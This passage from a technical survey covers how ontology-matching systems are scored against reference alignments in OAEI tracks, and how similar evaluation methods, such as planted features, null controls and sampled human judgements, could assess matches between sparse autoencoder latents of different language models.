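The conference scores are also slightly inflated for systems that return graded confidences, because the organizers use the reference to find the confidence threshold that gives each system its highest F1, and drop the pairs below it. Choosing a threshold this way can raise F1 a lot. In OAEI's circular economy track, which matches ontologies about reusing materials, Matcha returned 39 correct pairs and 222 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.255. A threshold of 0.9 removed 176 of the wrong pairs and none of the correct ones, which raised F1 to 0.60. Without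 the reference, a user would not have known where to set the threshold, especially since all the pairs with Matcha's highest confidence were wrong.

### Ranking scores

Ranking scores don't need a threshold. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025), which covers biomedical ontologies, has a ranking test alongside the ordinary matching test. For each class, the system receives the right match mixed with several plausible wrong ones and puts them in order. Hits at k is the share of classes whose right match is among the top k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which Yang and colleagues used for SAE-IDF, is the average of 1 divided by the right match's rank. If the right matches for three classes come 1st, 2nd and 10th, hits at 1 is 0.33, hits at 5 is 0.67 and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53.

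A system can rank well and still produce a poor alignment. These are results without training pairs from two Bio-ML tasks, one on body parts and one on drugs:

| Task | Matcher | MRR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Matcha | 0.950 | 0.641 |
| Body parts | BERTMapLt | 0.892 | 0.785 |
| Drugs | BioSTransMatch | 0.908 | 0.431 |
| Drugs | BERTMapLt | 0.849 | 0.724 |

On both tasks, the system with the higher MRR has the lower F1. The ranking test uses a short list of candidates that always includes a correct match, while the full task has thousands of candidates and some classes with no match. A high MRR is therefore good evidence that a system can rank candidates for an expert to check, but weak evidence that its own alignment will be accurate.

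### Credit for near misses

Standard precision and recall count "Car = Porsche" and "Boat = Porsche" as equally wrong. Ehrig and Euzenat proposed relaxed versions, which replace the number of exact matches with a sum that also gives partial credit to near misses. They pair each correspondence in the matcher's alignment with at most one in the reference, using the pairing with the highest total credit. In the simplest version, an exact match earns 1, and a correspondence that uses a direct parent or child of the correct class earns 0.5.

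In the car example, the matcher has one exact match and two near misses. It returned "Car = Porsche" instead of "Car = Automobile", and "Vehicle = Thing" instead of "Object = Thing". Its credit is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 out of 5, so relaxed precision and recall are both 0.4, up from 0.2. The silly alignment has no near misses and stays at 0.2.

Another version estimates how much work a person would need to correct the alignment. A near miss scores 0.6 if the right class is a parent of the returned one and 0.4 if it is a child, because classes usually have fewer parents than children and the right parent is quicker to find. In the car example, the right class is a parent in both near misses, which gives 2.2/5, or 0.44. Ehrig and Euzenat chose these weights because they seemed plausible and tried them on this one example, so the exact values mean little.

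### Credit for what follows logically

Two alignments can also have the same meaning but contain different correspondences. In 2007, Euzenat, in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation*, pointed out that a fully correct alignment can therefore have low precision. His semantic measures use Cn(X), the set of all correspondences that follow logically from an alignment X together with the two ontologies:

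Semantic precision = |A ∩ Cn(R)| / |A|

Semantic recall = |Cn(A) ∩ R| / |R|

A correspondence that the matcher returns is correct if it follows from the reference alignment, and a reference correspondence counts as found if it follows from the matcher's alignment.

Shvaiko, Euzenat and colleagues (2007), in *Description of alignment evaluation and benchmarking results*, compare the measures on two small ontologies about a company. The reference has four correspondences, where ≤ means "less general than" and ≥ means "more general than":

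- Employee = Worker
- Accounting = Headquarters
- Production ≤ Japan
- Marketing ≤ Spain

Three alignments differ from the reference alignment. "Split" replaces each equivalence with two correspondences, one with ≤ and one with ≥. "Narrower" keeps the equivalences but replaces Production and Marketing with a subclass of each, for example "Electronics ≤ Japan". "Wrong" keeps the equivalences but replaces the other two correspondences with incorrect ones.

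| Alignment | Standard precision, recall | Relaxed precision, recall | Semantic precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| Narrower | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The split alignment has the lowest standard precision of the three, although it means exactly the same as the reference. The semantic measures correct this and also show what the narrower alignment is missing. If all production is in Japan, then so is electronics production, but the reverse doesn't follow.

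The semantic measures also have flaws. Shvaiko and colleagues include another alignment that replaces the last two correspondences with "Electronics ≤ Worker" and "Computer ≤ Worker". Both already follow from "Employee = Worker", so they add no information, yet this alignment scores the same as the narrower one. A matcher could inflate its precision by adding such correspondences. An alignment with one right and one wrong correspondence has a semantic precision of 0.5, and adding eight trivial consequences of the right one would raise it to 0.9. A self-contradictory alignment would have a semantic recall of 1, because everything follows from a contradiction.

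Euzenat's research group acknowledges that a matcher can get artificially high scores on these measures. *On fixing semantic alignment evaluation measures* (David and Euzenat, 2008) proposes two remedies. One combines semantic measures with relaxed ones, and the other limits the set of possible correspondences so that evaluators can compare everything that follows from each alignment. All semantic measures require a reasoning program, whereas the standard ones only require comparing two lists. OAEI's main results still use the standard measures.

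### References from experts and medical databases

No scoring rule can make up for a correct pair missing from the reference, so how pairs get into the reference affects which matchers score well.

Experts approved the anatomy reference, but many of its pairs came from programs. According to Dragisic and colleagues, the curators began with a comparison of names, a preliminary comparison by experts, and a program that combined names, synonyms and structure. The synonyms came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large thesaurus that links medical vocabularies. Experts checked the results and kept 830 pairs. After further comparison with other tools and some changes to the ontologies, the first OAEI reference contained 1,544 pairs.

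This process probably missed some correct pairs that neither names nor known synonyms would suggest. Finding one of these pairs lowers a matcher's measured precision. The process may also favour matchers that use UMLS, because they are likely to find the same candidates.

Reference alignments take a lot of expert work to build, so many are small. In OAEI's digital humanities track, the eight hand-made references each contain between 6 and 53 pairs. On the smallest, missing one pair lowers recall by 17 percentage points.

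Bio-ML extracts much larger references from existing databases. Its disease pairs come from Mondo, which integrates disease concepts from around the world, and the rest come from UMLS. The five references have between 3,721 and 7,256 equivalences each. They reflect the decisions of database editors who were not building a test for matchers. A system that looks up synonyms in UMLS may also be using the database that some of the reference answers came from.

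A good score on one kind of reference may not carry over to another. Agent-OM had the second-best F1 on anatomy, at 0.92, but scored 0.21 on a Bio-ML task about tumours, where LogMap scored 0.74.

Subsumption pairs, in which one class is broader than the other, also complicate evaluation. *AgentMap* (2026) notes that Bio-ML keeps its equivalence and subsumption references separate, so such a benchmark can test a system on only one relation at a time. If the reference links a class to a broad target while the ontology also contains a closer match, a good matcher will return the closer one and lose a point. *AgentMap* instead builds tests in which each class has exactly one correct target and relation, and the system must identify both.

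Organizers can also create a reference by altering or translating an ontology, since they then know which entities correspond. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues warn that automatic alterations can be so extreme that even a person could not recognize the match, and suggest having people check the generated pairs. Faria, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) propose asking crowds whether a matcher can fairly be expected to find a given pair.

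### Crowd votes as degrees of agreement

Experts disagree about some pairs, but an ordinary reference treats every pair as equally certain. In *Conference v2.0*, Cheatham and Hitzler (2014) compared the conference reference with expert opinion and proposed a version that reflects people's confidence in each pair. In OAEI's version, a pair's confidence is the share of people who agreed that it was a match.

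OAEI (2025) uses these votes in two ways. The discrete evaluation keeps only the pairs that at least half of the people accept. The continuous evaluation uses the votes as weights. If 85% of people accept a pair and a matcher returns it with a confidence of 0.40, the matcher gets 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 of a correct match and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 of a miss. Missing a pair that most people accept therefore counts as a larger miss than missing a controversial one.

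The systems' F1 scores were much closer together with these references. They ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 on the original reference, but from 0.66 to 0.70 in the discrete evaluation and from 0.65 to 0.69 in the continuous one.

Part of the reason is that people voted only on pairs already in the reference, so the votes could remove pairs but not add any. LSMatch's precision was 0.88 before and after the discrete cut, so it had found hardly any of the pairs that the cut removed. Its recall rose from 0.42 to 0.53 only because the reference no longer contained many of the pairs it had missed. The size of the rise implies that the cut removed about a fifth of the reference. A matcher that finds a correct pair missing from the original reference still loses precision, no matter how many people would have agreed with the pair.

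### Wiki links and the partial-standard rule

Nobody can list all the correct pairs for very large inventories. OAEI's knowledge graph track compares data from eight fan wikis on subjects such as Star Wars and Marvel comics. The largest wiki has more than 210,000 instances. To build the reference alignment, experts matched the classes and properties, while the organizers matched instances using links that wiki editors had placed between pages in different wikis.

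The organizers used only links from sections with "link" in the heading, because a link doesn't always mean that two pages are about the same thing. They removed links where one page linked to several pages in the other wiki, or several pages linked to the same one. They also checked links to disambiguation pages by hand.

The result is a partial gold standard, since many entities have a counterpart but no link. Counting every unlisted pair as wrong would penalize matchers for right answers that no editor had linked. The organizers instead assume that each concept appears only once in each wiki, which leads to this rule:

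- If the reference has a partner for an entity and the matcher returns a different one, that counts as an error.
- If the matcher doesn't return a pair that is in the reference, that counts as a miss.
- If the reference has no pair for either entity, a returned pair doesn't count at all.

Suppose the reference contains only "Spock = Spock" and "Enterprise = USS Enterprise". A matcher returns "Spock = Spock", "Enterprise = Enterprise bridge", "Tribble = Tribble" and "Vulcan = Volcano". The last two pairs don't count because the reference has no pairs for Tribble or Vulcan, even though "Tribble = Tribble" is right and "Vulcan = Volcano" is wrong. That leaves one right pair, one error and one miss, so precision and recall are both 0.5.

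The rule is therefore lenient towards systems that return too many pairs. Matcha returned about 29,000 instance pairs per task, while DogMa, the best system overall, returned about 5,800. Their recall was almost the same, at 0.90 for Matcha on the four tasks it completed and 0.89 for DogMa on all five. If nearly all of Matcha's extra pairs had counted as errors, its precision would have been around 0.2, but it was 0.67. Most of the extra pairs probably involved entities with no known partner.

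Editors presumably also link well-known characters and places more often than obscure ones, so the links over-represent entities that may be easier to match by name. A baseline that compares only the main and alternative names had an F1 of 0.84 on instances. In 2025, DogMa became the first system to beat the baselines overall on the track.

### Agreement among matchers

Starting from the pairs that most matchers agree on takes less work. In an earlier version of the anatomy task, four of the five systems agreed on about 1,400 pairs. OAEI's *Results for the Anatomy Task* (2006) suggested checking these by hand to form the core of a gold standard. People would also check new pairs found by later systems, so the standard would become more complete over time.

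Without the manual check, a consensus reference mainly measures how closely a matcher agrees with the matchers that voted. If four of five matchers compare spelling and the fifth uses a medical thesaurus, only the fifth will find "kneecap = patella". The vote then excludes this pair from the reference, which lowers the fifth matcher's precision even though the pair is correct.

Related programs can also repeat each other's mistakes. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) reports a test on IES and HQDM, two ontologies of very general concepts for defence data. LogMap and its lighter version, LogMapLt, both equated "Event" in IES with "event" in HQDM, so a simple vote would have counted this mistake twice. The names are the same, but an event in HQDM is instantaneous. The correct counterpart is "activity", which neither program found.

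OAEI added a track on defence and security ontologies in 2026. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) describes a consensus alignment decided by votes from families of matchers, presumably so that several versions of one program can't outvote the rest. The organizers call it a silver standard and plan to work with domain experts. Voting by family prevents double counting, but it can't correct a mistake that unrelated matchers share. For example, many kinds of matchers might wrongly match two concepts because their names are identical.

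### Judged samples

After the matchers have run, evaluators can also judge a sample of their results. The Dutch library study of shared books did this, and Shvaiko and colleagues report that domain experts judged samples for a 2006 task on food vocabularies.

A random sample of matched pairs gives an unbiased estimate of precision if the judges are reliable. The sample has to be fairly large. If 90 of 100 pairs are right, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94. Comparing two systems whose precision differs by one or two percentage points would take thousands of judgements.

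Recall is harder to estimate, because a sample of returned pairs contains none of the pairs that every system missed. Pooling the correct pairs that any system found gives a denominator that is too small, so recall comes out too high. Instead, an expert can take randomly chosen classes from one ontology and search the other for their matches. This takes longer per class, but it can reveal pairs that no program would propose.

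### Correcting a reference

References change as people find errors. Dragisic and colleagues record these changes to the anatomy reference, which began with 1,544 pairs in 2007:

| Year | Change | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Removed 20 pairs with concepts that were not in the ontologies | 1,524 |
| 2010 | Removed 1 pair and changed 2 from equivalence to subsumption | 1,521 |
| 2011 | Removed 28 pairs and added 24 | 1,517 |

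The total is one more than the 1,516 they report. Their table swaps the two numbers for 2011, which would give 1,525, so the numbers in their text are probably right. Researchers have since reported more wrong and missing pairs, but by 2017 no domain experts had reviewed them.

Even a few such errors could change the ranking of the best systems. If 20 of Matcha's 73 "wrong" pairs were right but missing from the reference, adding them would raise its F1 from 0.941 to 0.948. That increase of 0.007 is about the size of the gap between Agent-OM and ALIN, which came second and third. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues say that existing strategies have reached a plateau on the older tasks. Errors in the references may hide some of the remaining differences between systems.

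### Whether to repair a reference logically

Until 2010, the anatomy reference alignment was incoherent because merging the two ontologies with it produced classes that could have no members. The organizers made the 2010 changes mainly to fix this.

The organizers of the conference track extended its original public reference alignment, which is not quite complete, and then repaired it to satisfy two principles. Under the consistency principle, an alignment must not make it impossible for any class to have members. Under the conservativity principle, it must not create new relations between concepts of the same ontology. LogMap's mistake about events violates only the second principle. It implies that every activity in HQDM is instantaneous, which changes the meaning of HQDM's own concepts.

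The argument for repairing a reference alignment is that people use alignments for reasoning, and a program will draw false conclusions from a faulty one. But the fault is sometimes in an ontology. If an ontology wrongly implies that two classes can't overlap, a repair may delete a correct correspondence from the reference alignment, and matchers that find that correspondence then lose precision.

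OAEI notes that a violation of conservativity, where an alignment creates a new relation within one ontology, can be a false alarm because the ontology may be missing a true relation. In its list of common violations, several matchers' alignments relate "record of attendance" to "city", which looks like an error. Others relate "invited speaker" to "conference participant", which seems reasonable.

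Repairing the reference could also favour systems that repair their own output, because they are likely to delete pairs similar to those removed from the reference. The conference results don't show an obvious advantage. All seven systems scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower in F1 on the repaired reference than on the original, and LogMap, which repairs its alignments, scored 0.04 lower. But the repaired reference also includes the added pairs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of repair.

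### Blind tests, tuning and memorization

Developers who can see the reference alignment can adjust a system until it scores well on that one task. OAEI kept the full reference for its anatomy track secret from 2007 to 2010 and made it public in 2011. For the conference ontologies, it publishes the original reference but keeps the repaired one secret.

Developers can sometimes work out hidden reference alignments from public ones. In the multilingual version of the conference task, for example, the organizers withhold the references for all tasks that involve two of the seven ontologies. But they made those references from the public English one, so a developer who could link the translated classes to the originals could recover most of the answers.

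OAEI allows developers to tune their systems on public references. A system may adapt to general properties of its input, such as German labels or a lack of instances, but it may not try to recognize a particular track, for example by looking for a certain class name or a string in a web address. Since 2011, the organizers have also tried to run every system on every track, which makes narrow tuning easier to notice.

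Machine learning systems need some known pairs for training, so Bio-ML has a setting that lets them use 30% of the reference and tests them on the other 70%. With training pairs, the F1 of a system called BioGITOM rose from 0.755 to 0.918 on one disease task. The two settings use different test sets, which may explain part of the gain. The scores of systems that ignored the training pairs also changed, by up to 0.04 in either direction.

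The split between training and test pairs can also leak answers. Suppose a training pair links a disease to "viral infection" in the other ontology, where "viral infection" is a kind of "infection". A test pair that links the same disease to "infection" then follows logically. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2024) reports that the organizers removed training pairs from which a system could deduce test pairs this way.

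Large language models raise a different problem because their training data may include any reference alignment that has been online for years. The test with bare identifiers by Lushnei and colleagues makes it less likely that their model had memorized the reference files, but the model could still have memorized pairs by name. A better test would use unpublished pairs that experts matched after the model's training ended.

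OAEI also can't always run these systems itself. It notes that the developers of Agent-OM, DRAL-OA and LogMapLLM supplied their own anatomy alignments, and Bio-ML accepts direct submissions on trust. When the reference alignment is public, the organizers can't independently confirm that the system produced the submitted alignment without using the reference.

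## Building a gold standard for matched features

Language models' feature dictionaries are learned, not written by people, so no author can say which latents in two models correspond, and no reference alignment exists. Without one, researchers cannot compute a matcher's precision or recall. Most studies instead report how similar the matched latents are, either as a mean correlation or as the share of pairs above a cut-off. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for example, pairs latents by Hungarian assignment and reports a "shared feature ratio", the share of latents whose partner passes a similarity threshold. Reporting only similarity is like publishing an ontology matcher's confidence scores without checking whether its matches are correct.

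### Scoring a matcher by its own measure

Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose comparing language models that each learned a single language. They would run the models on translations of the same sentences, correlate every pair of latents, choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and score it by its mean correlation. This score is circular because the matching step already maximises it, so no other one-to-one pairing can score higher, even if it is the correct one.

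Suppose most of the recipes in a corpus are in French. Model A's recipe latent might then correlate at 0.9 with model B's latent for French and at 0.8 with B's recipe latent. If matches are scored by correlation, a matcher would score higher for picking the French latent than for picking the correct one.

Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the score. If B has 16,384 latents unrelated to A's, with normally distributed activations, the best of them will have a correlation of about 0.12 over 1,000 sentences. Matching on half of the text and scoring on the other half removes this inflation, but it doesn't help with the recipes, because the same coincidence is in both halves.

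*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* gives an extreme example of features that have a perfect similarity score but different effects. It describes copies of SAEs that keep every decoder direction but swap the encoder rows among the latents, so matching by direction gives every latent a partner with a cosine of exactly 1. The test removes each latent and its partner separately and compares the resulting changes in the image encoder's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change, and none of the 640 pairs did.

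### A dictionary matched to its own copy

The easiest reference to build is a copy of an SAE with its latents shuffled, because the experimenter knows every correct pair. Paulo and Belrose describe such a copy. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* also rescales it, dividing each decoder direction by a positive number and multiplying the encoder row and offset by the same number, which leaves every latent's contribution unchanged. The matcher recovered the whole order, and all 640 sampled pairs passed the output test.

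Rotating the copy's activation space makes the test more like a comparison of two models. The latents still fire in the same places, so a matcher based on activations should be unaffected. A matcher that compares raw decoder directions should fail, but one that uses only the angles between directions within each dictionary should still work.

An experimenter could also delete latents from the copy to test whether a matcher can leave a latent unmatched. If the original has 10,000 latents and the copy keeps 7,000 of them, a matcher that matches every original latent has a precision of at most 0.70. Ontology evaluators similarly test matchers on altered ontologies.

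A matcher that fails to match a dictionary to a copy of itself has a bug or relies on something arbitrary, such as the axes. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that the matcher works, because the original and the copy have identical activations, and two real dictionaries never do.

### Planted features

Synthetic data offers a harder test with known answers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations as follows:

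1. Give each of 16,384 features a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, then adjust the directions to reduce their overlap.
2. Decide which features fire. The target rates run from 40% of samples down to 0.05%, some features tend to fire together, and about 34 fire at a time.
3. Apply a hierarchy. It has 128 trees containing 10,880 features, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of a parent's four children fires.
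4. Add up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.

The SAE receives only the sums as input. It has 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than their models have features. One score pairs latents with planted directions by Hungarian assignment and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Another treats each latent as a detector for its closest planted feature and computes an F-score by comparing when the two are active.

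The best SAEs reached an F-score of about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not fully separate. This complicates matching because a latent that mixes several planted features may have no correct partner.

SynthSAEBench has only one model. Two studies described earlier planted features in several:

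| | SynthSAEBench | *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Synthetic models | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 256 in each | 256, 192 and 128 |
| Features in only one model | Not applicable | 102 | None described |

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* counts a planted feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it. In 256 dimensions, a cosine that high is more than 12 standard deviations above the average for random directions. The second model's directions are an affine transformation of the first's, so a matcher that fits an affine map between the models has an advantage it might not have on real models.

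In the synthetic test by Ognev and colleagues, the shared dictionary also recovered more planted concepts than the separate SAEs did, and the gain was largest in the narrowest model.

A two-model version of SynthSAEBench would make a good test for matchers. Both models could share one record of which features fire, with each having its own random feature directions. Two latents would correspond if they recovered the same planted feature. If model A's latent recovered a parent feature and model B's recovered one of its children, the correct relation would be "more general than", so the hierarchy would also provide a reference for relations. The evaluation should separate the features the matcher misses from those the SAEs miss. If each SAE independently recovers 80% of the features, only 64% have a latent in both SAEs, and no matcher can pair the rest.

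Results on synthetic data can depend heavily on the training set-up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations from nested subsets of their latents, recovered planted features best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on the same benchmark, with other settings and a slightly different score, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. With 100 active latents, they scored 0.375, compared with 0.825 for the best design. Comparisons between matchers should therefore use the same pairs of dictionaries.

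A more basic limit is that every planted feature is a single linear direction, while some features in a language model may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should correlate. And planted features have no text, so they can't be used to test matchers that use descriptions.

Synthetic data can also test the scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether common measures of SAE quality follow the true quality of synthetic SAEs. These included a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, and damaged SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder. A score for alignments could be checked the same way. Swapping 10% of the partners in a correct alignment should lower the score, and swapping 20% and then 50% should lower it further.

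### Concepts with labelled examples

For real models, labelled text can provide some of the correct matches. If annotators have marked every place name in a corpus, an evaluator can find the latent in each model that best detects place names and treat those two latents as a correct pair.

In a related test, Ognev and colleagues took latents that detect a labelled concept in one model and measured how well the corresponding latents detect it in another. They used average precision, which is high when a latent activates most strongly on examples of the concept. Across the ten concepts in their table, the corresponding latents scored 78% to 104% of the original with SAEs matched post hoc, and 99% to 100% with SharedSAE. However, the original scores were only 0.15 to 0.43, so many of these latents were poor detectors to begin with, and two latents can be equally poor at detecting a concept without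 representing the same thing.

Labels also cover only the concepts that someone thought to annotate. They can give a fair estimate of recall for place names, but not for a whole dictionary.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterVenchA, the closest thing to a benchmark for cross-model matching. It adapts tests of single SAEs, such as detecting a labelled concept from a few latents, to measure whether the result transfers to another model. Its translation score measures how well one model's latents can rebuild and control another model's activations, and its concept consistency score measures whether the same latent stands for the same concept in both models.

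Translation and consistency scores can differ greatly. A dictionary trained for translation between image models scored 0.73 on translation and 0.22 on consistency, while one trained for consistency scored 0.14 and 0.60. A crosscoder scored 0.79 on consistency when both models contributed to its latents, but 0.00 with each model's encoder alone.

Dhimoila and colleagues also checked the benchmark against human judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a latent in one model, then chose which of two sets of images came from the corresponding latent in another. For latents with high alignment scores, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for dictionaries trained without alignment. If participants were only guessing on those dictionaries, they would have been right about 73% of the time on the high-scoring latents. The odds for high-scoring latents were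 1.5 times those for latents that had low alignment scores but were good in other respects.

This is useful support, but InterVenchA can't give a matcher's precision, because it scores a pair of dictionaries as a whole and doesn't list the correct pairs as a reference alignment would. It also relies on proxies, as Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge. One is a cross-model version of targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few latents damages detection of one concept more than others. Chanin found that the original, single-model version can give lower scores the longer an SAE trains. Nobody appears to have audited the cross-model version in the same way.

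### Agreement between kinds of evidence

As in ontology alignment, agreement among matchers is weak evidence that their matches are correct if they share the same errors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares nearest-neighbour matching with Hungarian assignment on the same decoder cosines. The two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978, but this is not evidence that matching by decoder cosine finds the right partners.

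*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a matcher based on encoder rows and one based on decoder directions can choose the same partner for a feature even when few pairs are closely aligned. Each matcher has to return the best available candidate, even if it is a poor one, so their agreement doesn't show that the match is good, although encoder rows and decoder directions look like separate evidence.

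Ablation can also add less evidence than it seems to. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the result of the output test was predictable from what each latent adds at its own layer. Let c be the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ the co-activation and r the ratio of the two latents' overall activation strengths. The relative squared difference between their contributions is:

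layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

If all three numbers are 1, the error is 0. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and r is 1, the error is 0.38, above the cut-off of 0.25. This rule wrongly predicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 outcomes in each setting. One of its errors persisted on new images, where the layer error was 0.18 but the output error was 0.45. Ablation can therefore reveal mistakes that a comparison at the layer misses, but its results are far from independent of that comparison.

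Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction and co-activation don't constrain each other, so agreement between them is more informative. Even then, a consensus list will contain mostly easy pairs. It can serve as a core of probable matches, but a matcher's recall on that core will overstate its recall on the rest.

### What each null control rules out

Null controls measure how good the results look when there is nothing to find. They differ in what they break:

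| Control | Explanation that it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of trained latents | Any two latents would look this similar |
| Text rows shuffled in one model before matching | The similarity comes from choosing the best of many candidates |
| Random or partly frozen dictionary | Any dictionary of this size and sparsity would match as well |
| Untrained network | The shared text and tokens are enough to produce the matches |

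Random pairing is the easiest control to beat. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* swapped the latents' partners, and none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed the output test. Between 12% and 70% of properly matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

One of Zhou and Salhan's planned baselines shuffles the order of one model's latents before matching. Hungarian assignment finds the same best pairing in any order, so this baseline would score the same as the real comparison. Shuffling the matched partners afterward would fix this. Another of their baselines shuffles the sentences in one model and then matches again. This is a stricter control because the matching can still pick out the best accidental correlations. With running text, shuffling whole documents is better because it preserves activations that last over several tokens.

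A random dictionary has to resemble the real one in how often its latents fire. Yang and colleagues gave theirs the same average number of active latents as the SAE, but its median was only 50 and 11% of its latents never fired on the calibration text. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random. In one setting, however, those SAEs had 1,177 active latents per token, compared with 552 for the trained ones, so the random directions weren't the only difference. Yang and colleagues also decided in advance to keep their paper's title only if the real dictionary did significantly better than the random one in at least 12 of 16 comparisons.

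An untrained network, such as the randomised Pythia model that Lan and colleagues tested, still receives the same tokens as a trained one, so it can produce latents for particular words. Matches that do no better than those from an untrained network are weak evidence of anything the models learned.

A matcher can beat all four controls and still be wrong about most pairs. For example, station latents and timetable latents fire together far more often than chance because their subjects are related, even though they mean different things. The controls can rule out coincidence, but establishing equivalence requires judging the pair itself.

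### A sampled evaluation

The protocol proposed below for making such judgements combines practices from ontology matching. No published study appears to have applied all of it to latents.

Suppose a matcher proposes 10,000 pairs, and judges examine a random sample of 200 and accept 160. The estimated precision is 0.80. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.745 to 0.855.

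Judges make mistakes, which can bias this figure. If they wrongly accept a share f of the bad pairs and wrongly reject a share m of the good ones, then:

true precision = (share accepted − f) / (1 − f − m)

With error rates of 10% in both directions, the corrected figure is (0.80 − 0.10)/0.80, or 0.875. The correction also widens the margin to about 0.07. But if the judges wrongly accept 20% of bad pairs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones, the figure stays at 0.80. Because the correction depends on the direction of the errors, the evaluation has to measure both rates.

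Hidden test pairs with known answers can be used to check the judges' accuracy. Matching pairs could each consist of a latent from a dictionary and the same latent from a copy of that dictionary, shown with different passages. Non-matching pairs could each consist of a latent and its nearest wrong neighbour. Randomly chosen non-matching pairs would be too easy to reject, which would make the judges seem more accurate than they are.

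An error rate of 10% is plausible for language models. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two models scored hypotheses about single latents and agreed on 87% of pass decisions for one score and 80% for another. If both judges have the same error rate and err independently, 80% agreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. Mistakes they share would not show up in this figure. The system's decisions also agreed with those of two human annotators on 95% and 92.5% of 40 latents, but judging whether two latents are equivalent may well be harder than judging a hypothesis about one.

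Measuring recall requires a second sample, as it does in ontology alignment. Evaluators take 100 random latents from A and search B's dictionary exhaustively for counterparts. Suppose they find counterparts for 70 of the latents, and the matcher returned 49 of those pairs. Its recall is 49/70, or 0.70, give or take 0.11. Any partner it proposed for the other 30 latents is an error.

Nobody can read examples for all 16,384 latents in B, so the search needs a shortlist. It should combine the top candidates by correlation, containment, descriptions and effects on the output. A shortlist based only on correlation would miss the same counterparts as a correlation matcher and make the matcher's recall look too high. If the search missed eight counterparts that the matcher also missed, the true recall would be 49/78, or 0.63.

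Each sample provides a check on the other. If A has 16,384 latents and 70% have one counterpart each, there are about 11,470 correct pairs. A precision of 0.80 means the matcher found 8,000 of them, a recall of 0.70. The corrected precision of 0.875 would give a recall of 0.76, which is within the margin of error. A large gap would suggest that the search is missing counterparts or that the judges' standards differ between the samples.

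### What the judges see and record

Judges should see passages from text that the matcher did not use, with the activations of both latents marked. The passages should include both weak and strong activations. In some passages, only one of the two latents should fire, because these are the most useful for telling a station latent from a railway latent. Judges should not see the matcher's score or the automatic descriptions, which could influence them.

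Participants should be able to label a pair of features as equivalent, broader, narrower, overlapping, unrelated or unclear, because asking only "same or different?" would hide broader and narrower matches. A forced choice like the one in Dhimoila and colleagues' study is easier for participants, but it only shows that one candidate is closer than another.

At least two people should judge each pair independently, and the evaluators should publish every vote instead of just the majority's. The share of votes can then serve as a weight, as in the conference ontologies. Raw agreement can be misleading, so the evaluators should also report Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance. Two judges who each accept 80% of the pairs at random will agree on 68% of them. For judges with those acceptance rates, 80% agreement is only (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 38%, of the possible improvement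 over chance. The evaluators should also examine disagreements, since one judge's "equivalent" and another's "broader" may mean that the passages did not include enough weak activations.

### Separate scores for rare and frequent latents

Frequent latents are easier to match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs trained on different kinds of data and finds, in all eight comparisons, that latents frequent in both kinds of data were more likely to have a match.

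A single overall score can hide a difference in precision between rare and frequent latents. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 proposed pairs involve rare latents and have a precision of 0.78, while the other 1,000 involve frequent latents and have a precision of 0.98. The overall precision is 0.80, close to that of the rare latents. If the frequent latents account for 95% of all firings, weighting each pair by its firings gives 0.97, close to the precision of the frequent latents.

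A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of the frequent pairs. It would be better to judge 100 from each group, report the two scores separately, and weight them by group size for an overall figure. Ognev and colleagues also sampled by frequency when they tested descriptions, using 20 latents that fire on at least 1% of tokens, 60 that fire on 0.1 to 1%, and 20 that fire less often.

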